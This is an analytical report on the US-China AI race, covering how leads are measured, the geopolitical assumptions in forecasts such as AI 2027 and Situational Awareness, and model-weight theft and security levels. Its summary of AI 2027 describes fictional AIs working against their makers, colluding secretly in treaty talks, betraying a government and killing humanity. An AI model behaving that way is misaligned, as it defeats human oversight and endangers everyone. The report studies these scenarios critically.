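# Geopolitical risks to a U.S.-led AI race: Chinese espionage, export controls, international agreements and their effect on AI timelines

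## What does it mean to say that the United States leads an AI race?

The AI race is the competition to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. It is mainly between companies in the United States and China, and both governments are increasingly involved. American companies lead in the fairly narrow sense that they have built the most capable models of the day (frontier models) since 2023, and Chinese companies have matched those models some months later. Many forecasters expect the same American companies to build, within a few years, AI that outperforms people at most work. Espionage, limits on chip exports, sabotage or an agreement between governments could change when that happens or who gets there first. The size of the effect depends a good deal on what the lead consists of and how long it is.

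### The inputs and who supplies them

Better models come from more or better chips, energy, algorithms, data and researchers. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips, though Google designs its own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative, which Chinese factories produce with older equipment. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. But China has the advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States.

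The other inputs cross borders more easily. Researchers publish many of their algorithms, the methods for designing and training models. Those that companies keep to themselves are called algorithmic secrets. Training data starts with text and code from the internet, which both sides can collect, and companies add material that they pay people to write. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in November that some American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. Many researchers in American laboratories earned their first degrees in China. According to Stanford University figures in Caixin Global (2026), Chinese work makes up 41% of top AI papers, while the United States leads in notable models (50 to 30) and drew $285.9 billion in private investment.

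Chips and energy provide compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment with models. Analysts often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A better algorithm gets the same result from fewer steps, so compute alone is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year.

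Suppose an American laboratory trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of a reference year, so its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese laboratory has 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and methods twice as efficient as the reference, so its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The American laboratory leads by a factor of 5 in physical compute and 7.5 in effective compute. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a factor of 7.5 is a lead of about ten and a half months. If the Chinese laboratory learned the American methods but gained no chips, the factor would fall to 5 and the lead to a little over eight months.

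These numbers are invented, but the second factor can matter a lot in practice. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, took about a fifth of that, yet it scores 145 on Epoch's capability scale, compared with 126 for GPT-4. On the same scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Algorithms in the strict sense probably don't explain all of Kimi's improvement over GPT-4. Better data and distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, also help.

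### The contestants and their aims

Three American companies were clearly ahead in early December 2026. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth.

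The Chinese field is more crowded. MiniMax, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai each had the strongest Chinese model by some measure at some point in 2026, and large firms such as Alibaba and Xiaomi also train models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, yet investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government body that tests AI models.

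The leading American companies mostly sell access to their best models and don't release the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Chinese companies often publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. The House Committee on Homeland Security regards these open-weight releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models.

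Who leads an AI race depends on its goal, and the United States and China probably don't have the same one. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was beginning to aim for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Someone with that aim cares most about who gets there first. Chinese officials talk more about how AI is used. According to the preface to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), China presented AI at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai as something to spread through every industry and share with poorer countries. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes American policy as a bet on frontier models that could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

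The contrast is not absolute, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that he is pursuing artificial general intelligence, and American companies sell to as many ordinary businesses as they can. Still, it affects who is winning. If the goal is adoption, price matters as much as capability, and the Chinese position on price has changed quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found Chinese models selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of American counterparts, according to a translation in Huxiu. By December, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08, Huxiu reports.

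### Measuring a lead in months

The usual way to measure the lead is to count the months between the release of the follower's newest model and the date the leader first had one as good. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 144.6 on Epoch AI's scale, which combines dozens of tests. Epoch AI's record of frontier models puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the same level on 31 March 2025, which makes the lag eight months. But the margin of error around DeepSeek's score runs from 141 to 147, and the frontier was at those levels around December 2024 and April 2025, so the lag could be anything from about seven months to nearly a year.

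Two models rarely match so closely. When they don't, one can compare with the leader's next weaker or next stronger model, which will overstate or understate the gap, or draw a smooth line through all the releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the smooth line.

CAISI rates models on a scale like the one used in chess. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so where the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds ten times in eleven. CAISI (2026), an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, used this method to estimate a lag of about eight months, since the model, from April 2026, performed like GPT-5 from the previous August (Digital Today). Artificial Analysis reports gaps in points and does not convert them to months. In April, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight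 models, all Chinese, 6 points behind GPT-5.5. The firm replaced much of its test set in October, and the new index is a weighted average of nine tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Epoch AI has also published a newer figure, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, and only indirectly China with the United States.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and U.S. models, 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
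| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Artificial Analysis | Best open-weight and best closed model, October 2026 | 12 points |
| Huxiu, from Artificial Analysis | MiniMax-M4 and Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 18 points |

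Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis moved 60% of its index to tests with private questions or answers, the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and the questions leak into training data. CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2. On a public set of competition mathematics, the model scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, but that test was nearly too easy to distinguish between models. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and GPT-5.5 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests.

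Reports of a gap of a few percent deserve particular caution, because a percentage difference in scores doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time. Near the top of an easy test, a 3% gap may represent a lead of half a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) judged in April that the gap between top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) gives the figure behind that judgment, an American lead of 2.7% in March. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October, a few weeks before the private tests quadrupled the gap on the Artificial Analysis index.

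Observers disagreed most about Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, and that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cites analysts who thought the gap could shrink to "weeks". The gap looked wider in the hacking tests in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never turned one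 into full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind and guessed six.

Strictly, a lead is the time the follower *will need* to match what the leader can do today. Nearly all published figures instead count how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01 separates the two measures. They agree only if both sides progress at the same pace, which the two countries have not done lately. In about six weeks to early December, the best American score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, according to Huxiu. An 18-point gap represents less than four months of progress at the American pace but two years at the Chinese pace. Six weeks is far too short a period to extrapolate from, since scores jump whenever a company releases a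 model, but the same gap can look short or long depending on whose pace one uses.

The evidence up to mid-2026 suggests a lag of four to eight months for publicly released models. The lag had been shrinking, at least in hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The autumn scores suggest that the lag has since grown again, though neither Epoch AI nor CAISI has yet estimated by how many months.

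### Models that outsiders cannot test

Those figures mostly compare publicly available models, and companies finish models before they release them. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post, works through one case. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggested a gap of under two months. But in February Anthropic was already using a much stronger model, Mythos, internally, whereas Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. Allowing for that, the post estimates a gap of about six months.

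Chinese companies may also hold models back, and outsiders can't check how long either side waits. American companies probably wait longer, because Chinese companies that publish their weights to win users have less reason to delay. A company can also use an unreleased model in its own research. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models has risen from under 1% to 26%. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a lead of a few months inside the laboratory is worth more than it used to be, which may be what Zvi means by "the months are denser now".

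### Slowing, speeding and redirecting

Political events can shorten the lead in such a race by slowing the leader or speeding up the follower. We can't tell from a shrinking lead alone which has happened, although the two have quite different effects on when AI milestones are reached.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and on course to reach some capability in January 2029. If an event delays the leader by four months, the capability first arrives in May, with the leader still two months ahead. If the delay is ten months, the follower gets there first, in July, so the capability arrives only six months late. Speeding up the follower by four months doesn't change the January date. The follower would have to gain more than six months to bring the first arrival forward, and it would then get there before the leader. All this assumes that the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's.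 In practice, Chinese companies learn from American papers and models, so slowing the leader may also slow the follower, and the delay can then exceed the original lead.

The same event can slow one country and help the other. A researcher who leaves San Francisco for Beijing takes labor from the United States and brings knowledge to China. While chips are scarce, a chip that goes to a Chinese buyer is one that an American laboratory cannot have. Theft of weights or methods helps the thief at once and slows the victim indirectly, because the victim then restricts access to information, isolates its networks and vets its staff, which takes time from research.

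Other events redirect the race. Companies might stop releasing their best models, a government might take control of the laboratories or turn their work toward weapons, or the two governments might agree on a joint limit. These changes can determine who controls the resulting technology and for what purpose, even if technical progress continues at the same pace for a while. Secrecy would also make the lead much harder to measure, because every estimate in months depends on models that outsiders can test.

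## What do optimistic AI forecasts assume about geopolitics?

A forecaster can be optimistic about how soon powerful AI will arrive or about how well things will go once it does. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), probably the best-known fast forecast, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in one of the two endings the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also expects powerful AI soon and thinks it could do enormous good. Geopolitics matters to both kinds of optimism, because a war could delay AI and a close race could leave too little time to make it safe.

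### Extending the trend

The simplest fast forecasts extrapolate a trend. The evaluation group METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. On coding tasks, the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that, according to METR figures that Kokotajlo and colleagues use in their forecast. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a working year of 2,000 hours takes about eleven doublings, which is more than six years at the older pace and less than four at the newer one.

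This calculation rests on political assumptions, even though it doesn't include governments. Past doublings depended on a growing supply of chips, electricity and researchers, and anyone who extends the line assumes that the supply keeps growing. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so the trend does cover a period of conflict over chips. But the best models in those years were American, so the trend shows how the leader progressed while its government restricted the follower. It provides very little evidence about what would happen if the leader lost its own supply.

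*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examined electricity, chip manufacturing, data and the delays inside very large training runs, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. These limits are technical and economic, unlike a blockade of Taiwan, and one can accept the estimate without a view on how likely a blockade is.

### Situational Awareness

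In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive by 2027. He had previously worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. According to an article in Lawfare, he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

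He also extrapolates, splitting progress into separate gains and multiplying them, as Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. In the chapter summaries that Bmann Consulting reposted, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2, so together they multiply effective compute by ten. If physical compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the yearly factor would fall to 3.2, and the same progress would take twice as long. The real slowdown would probably be worse, since laboratories need compute to test new algorithms.

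Unlike METR and Epoch, Aschenbrenner discusses China at length. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects China to catch up by building more than the United States and stealing the algorithms. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that theft would be trivial. Some people argue that stolen methods are of little use without their developers' practical know-how. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs, and that someone could explain the missing recipe in an hour-long phone call.

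He also thought these secrets mattered more than chips. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that the coming algorithmic breakthroughs would soon be worth more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and that the laboratories would leak them to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. The prediction is hard to check because a successful theft might never become public.

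Aschenbrenner was less confident than many Americans that export controls on chips would hold China back. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave only two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. The cost difference for a whole data center would be even smaller. By his figures, making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of the selling price, and chips account for 50% to 60% of the cost of a data center. If manufacturing cost three times as much and the seller's margin stayed the same in dollars, the data center would cost at most 24% more. This is a good argument about price, but it doesn't show how many chips China can make, which Aschenbrenner called a critical open question.

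He expected electricity to be the tighter limit for the very largest clusters, and he thought China had the advantage there. A trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. His American timeline therefore depends on a large industrial mobilization. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he predicts that investors will spend trillions of dollars before 2030 and that American electricity production will grow by tens of percent.

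In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the U.S. government will take over much of the work of AI development. He expects the leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. He compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect it to slow progress much. He thinks the government will respond as it did to Covid in March 2020, late and clumsily at first but then very fast.

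He is more uncertain about war. Analysts placed a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan around 2027, close to his date for AGI, and he saw "a real chance" of a world war at the same time. He adds that "all bets are off" in that case, so his AGI date seems to depend on avoiding such a war, or at least one that stops chips from leaving Taiwan.

Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that nuclear arms control can be stable when each side has thousands of weapons, because a country that secretly builds a few more gains little. He thinks an AI treaty would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where the first country to cheat gains a great deal, because a few months of secret AI progress could be decisive. He instead proposes that the democracies build a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety, perhaps pausing for six months at a critical point. Once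 China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on dangerous uses.

China was only four to eight months behind the U.S. in public models up to mid-2026, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of the U.S. lead. The two-year margin in his plan doesn't exist.

### Amodei's democratic coalition

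Amodei starts from a more optimistic view but reaches a similar strategy. Kokotajlo and colleagues quote his statement that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly will by 2030. Most of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is about what such AI could do for health, poverty and science. He also proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries.

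The coalition would then have two kinds of leverage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes Amodei describing them as "robust military superiority" and an offer to distribute the benefits of powerful AI to countries that support the coalition's strategy. He hopes that even the strongest adversaries will eventually prefer the benefits to a contest they can't win. Like Aschenbrenner, he would have the coalition take the lead before it offers this bargain.

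The plan depends heavily on chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei estimated that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI. If not, the United States and its allies would have it alone for a while, and might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI. Neither essay considers that China might copy the finished model. Running stolen weights would take far fewer chips than developing the model did, so theft could undo much of what the controls achieved.

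### AI 2027 up to the split

*AI 2027* makes many of the same assumptions in a month-by-month story about fictional companies. OpenBrain is in the lead, with other companies three to nine months behind, and DeepCent is the leading Chinese company.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China joins the race in earnest in mid-2026. It has about 12% of the world's AI compute, from smuggled chips, legal imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary orders Chinese companies to share their research and starts building a huge, heavily guarded data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Nearly half of China's AI compute soon works for a group led by DeepCent, and over 80% of new chips go to the Tianwan site.

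Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. If the spies act at once, they get Agent-1, which speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by half. If they wait, they may get something better or find themselves locked out. They wait, and in February 2027 they take Agent-2, which triples the pace. Using an insider's credentials, they copy the 2.5-terabyte file in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. (The authors' *Security Forecast* supplement gives their reasons for thinking this possible.)

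The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little harm because China has disconnected its main site from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain closes many of its external connections and vets its staff, which slows its work only slightly. By March it has Agent-3, which outperforms the best human programmers. In August OpenBrain's AI multiplies its pace of research by 25, compared with 10 for DeepCent, which is two months behind.

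The theft hardly changes when each new capability first appears, because OpenBrain still gets there first and on almost the same schedule. But it keeps China close, which matters in October, when a leaked memo reveals evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the main argument for doing so is that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then branches depending on how the committee votes.

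### Two endings and their deals

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November, China is three months behind, and its leader fears both American power and AI that nobody controls. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president they see no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees. The two countries build up AI-designed weapons until 2029, when their AIs propose a treaty under which one shared successor will replace both systems. The successor serves the AIs' own goals, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly all humans with biological weapons.

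In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and loses its lead, because the more transparent model it builds instead speeds up research 20-fold rather than 70-fold. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to transfer most of the compute of five rival American companies to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. In December 2027, China wants a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspection body, but the two sides don't trust each other and reach no agreement. American cyberattacks and the defenses against them slow DeepCent by 25%, and later by 40%.

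The two countries do agree to a treaty in July 2028, when their AIs are already superhuman and do most of the negotiating. Only the American AI is loyal. The two AIs secretly agree to divide the resources of space, and the Chinese AI betrays its own government, which falls around 2030. Both countries install chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and the United States ends up controlling a world government.

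The U.S. and Chinese governments never agree to slow AI down before superintelligence in either ending of *AI 2027*. In the slowdown ending, the United States decides by itself to slow down, which delays superintelligence only from December 2027 to April 2028. No one invades Taiwan, although Chinese hawks recommend it and Taiwanese factories still supply more than 80% of America's AI chips. Geopolitics mostly makes people hurry. *AI 2027* does describe sabotage that slows China, but nothing cuts off the American supply of chips, power or researchers for long.

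### Revised dates and events so far

In the foreword to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the authors' median dates at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035 and that the scenario shows roughly their mode, the single most likely date. The medians are later than the mode because the forecasts have a long tail of late dates. The authors also thought the progress shown in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

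They have since moved their forecast dates both earlier and later. Around the end of 2025, they revised their forecast to put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The newspaper compared the new dates with 2027, which made the change look larger than it was.

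Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The project considers an automated coder to exist when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The reasons for the change included a new version of METR's measurements and results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in mid-2026, shortened the timelines slightly further.

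Other forecasters have moved the same way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's estimate of the probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

Events up to December 2026 resemble the story in some ways. The story's six-month Chinese lag in mid-2026 was about right for public models. American companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, as OpenBrain does. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all near the front, whereas the story has one company well ahead.

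Chinese companies still compete with one another and often publish their weights, whereas in the story they merge into a single guarded project. There, China gets American technology through spies, stolen weights and poached secrets, but not through distillation.

The scenario sets the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, so it is too early to say whether that prediction is right. The authors' later revisions suggest the theft would happen later. In the scenario, it comes a month before the superhuman coder arrives, so an automated coder in mid-2028 would delay the theft by more than a year. The delay would give China more time to build chips and plan a theft, and American laboratories more time to prevent one.

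### Criticisms and replies

The most technical criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its timelines model. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes as titotal, objects to the assumption that time horizons may double faster and faster. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at a minute or a day. The assumed curve therefore largely determines the forecast date before anyone measures today's AI.

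Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections but defended the model's general shape. He and his coauthors think that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, so later doublings ought to be easier. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much faster each doubling should be, and the forecast date is sensitive to that number. The group has since replaced the model. The newer one uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It can at least account for a chip shortage, which would delay the date when a company has that compute.

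A political objection is that forecasting a race may help start one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* treats AI as a matter of national survival, which makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Aschenbrenner had anticipated part of this in *The Project*, where he insists that his main claim is descriptive and that the government will get involved whether people like it or not. I don't think that fully answers the objection, because officials who believe a race is inevitable have less reason to look for a way out of it.

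Some readers also take *AI 2027* as an argument for racing China, understandably, since China steals the model and, in the better ending, the United States recovers its lead by concentrating compute and sabotaging its rival. The authors reply that the scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation. They endorse the vote to slow down but reject many of the other choices in both endings. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, stresses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the arms race leads both countries to cut corners on safety.

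The AI Futures Project's later *Early US policy priorities for AGI* calls a government-backed race with China "pretty terrible" compared with a deal, and estimates that a deal would cut the risk of a takeover, by AI or by people using it, by at least half. The story's race ending supports that view, since the committee keeps using a dangerous model out of fear of China. But the story contains no example of a deal that works before superintelligence, so it doesn't show what the group would prefer.

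Aschenbrenner and Amodei also both assume that a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination", a definition cited in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that either country will hold such a lead for long. Whether a short lead becomes decisive depends largely on how much automated research magnifies it. If progress stays near its present pace, the follower will probably have similar AI within a year, and the leader may never be able to dictate terms.

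### The assumptions side by side

"Silent" means that the forecast states no assumption on the point. The column for Amodei covers his essays of October 2024 and January 2025.

| Assumption | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 | Amodei | METR and Epoch AI trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Stated: China can easily steal algorithms, and later weights | Stated: China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 | Silent | Silent |
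| Chip supply | Stated: U.S. supply grows enormously; China can make adequate chips | Stated: U.S. supply keeps growing; China has 10–12% of world compute | Stated: democracies secure their own supply and restrict China's | METR silent; Epoch AI states that manufacturing can keep growing |
| War | Stated as a real chance that would upset the forecast | Stated: threats and cyberattacks, but no invasion of Taiwan | Silent on a war over Taiwan | Silent |
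| State control | Stated: a U.S. government project by 2027 or 2028 | Stated: China centralizes in 2026; U.S. control tightens in 2027 | Silent on control of the laboratories | Silent |
| Agreement | Stated: none until the United States is clearly winning | Stated: none until after superintelligence | Stated: adversaries accept terms once the democracies lead | Silent |

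## Could China steal a frontier model, and what would preventing it cost?

A determined Chinese intelligence operation could probably steal a frontier model today, although no such theft is publicly known. An American lab would need a year or more, and a lot of government help, to build defenses that could stop such an operation. Those defenses would also slow the lab's research, though estimates of how much are still mostly guesswork. How much a theft would help China depends on whether it obtains the model's weights or the methods used to produce them.

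### Weights and secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights has a finished model, which they can run, train further and strip of its safeguards. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That fits in the memory of a single server with eight recent Nvidia chips, whereas training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips for months. But large-scale automated research would need thousands of servers, so a shortage of chips would still limit what China got from the theft.

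Stolen weights also go out of date. If a Chinese laboratory that is six months behind steals the leader's best model, it gains about six months, because it would have built an equally good model in that time anyway. It gains more if the stolen model speeds up its research in the meantime, which is why the theft matters so much in *AI 2027*.

Unlike a stolen model, a stolen training method still leaves the thief to pay for a training run. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient gains the thief about two months. The gain carries over to every later model until the thief would have found the method independently or a better one replaces it. Since the leader keeps finding new methods, a spy has to keep stealing them to keep up.

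Because China is short of chips, stealing a method would help it get more out of the training compute it already has, while stealing the weights would give it a model that it lacks the compute to train.

Secrets are much harder to guard than weights, partly because they are so small. Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), the supplement to *AI 2027*, treats a laboratory's most important findings from the past month as 10 kilobytes of text, or a few pages, and counts the loss of a single kilobyte as a failure. It puts the weights at two terabytes, which is two billion times as large as that kilobyte (Dean gives the difference as about a million times). Around a thousand employees at a leading company had broad access to such findings, and many could probably reproduce them from memory, so a rival can get some of them legally by hiring employees.

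RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* likewise argues that a company can gather its weights in a few guarded places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of model theft uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines five matching security levels. The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose head coauthored the report. RAND's later work on secrets counts 44 and has its own five levels.

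The table gives the attacker classes as Dean restates them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget | Team and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | About 10 people, several months |
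| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million | About 100 people, a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | About 1,000 people, several years |

Each step up the scale raises the attacker's budget tenfold or a hundredfold. States carry out more than a hundred class-four operations each year. China could certainly mount a class-five operation, and a frontier model is an obvious target for one.

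A system can meet any of these levels and still be breached. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) briefly defines a level 4 system as one that can likely stop most standard operations by leading agencies, and a level 5 system as one that can plausibly be claimed to stop most of their top-priority operations. Dean uses a stricter test, which requires a 95% chance of preventing the attacker from stealing the weights in under two months.

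### Where the laboratories stand

Companies don't publish their levels, so outsiders estimate them. Dean thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weights in December 2024, mainly because about a thousand employees at such a company could interact with the weights in their daily work. He thought Google might be at level 3. He considered security for secrets so relaxed that a fairly amateur attempt to steal them could succeed. He expected little improvement during 2025, because broad access to the weights helps researchers and Chinese open models were close behind anyway. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though he expected that practice to fade.

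According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, some developers had promised more by early 2026, committing to protect their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to level 3, while others had made no public commitment. The review also cites research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit that brings together engineers from frontier laboratories, government security specialists and data center firms. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets a goal for laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. The AI Futures Project's spring forecast put the median date for an automated coder at mid-2028. Even if the task force meets its goal, laboratories may spend months using AI that speeds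 up research before they can protect it from a state.

### Why *AI 2027* has only one theft

Dean thinks a state is likely to steal a frontier model. In anonymous polls at AI security workshops, attendees strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most people, but they also know more about the defenses.

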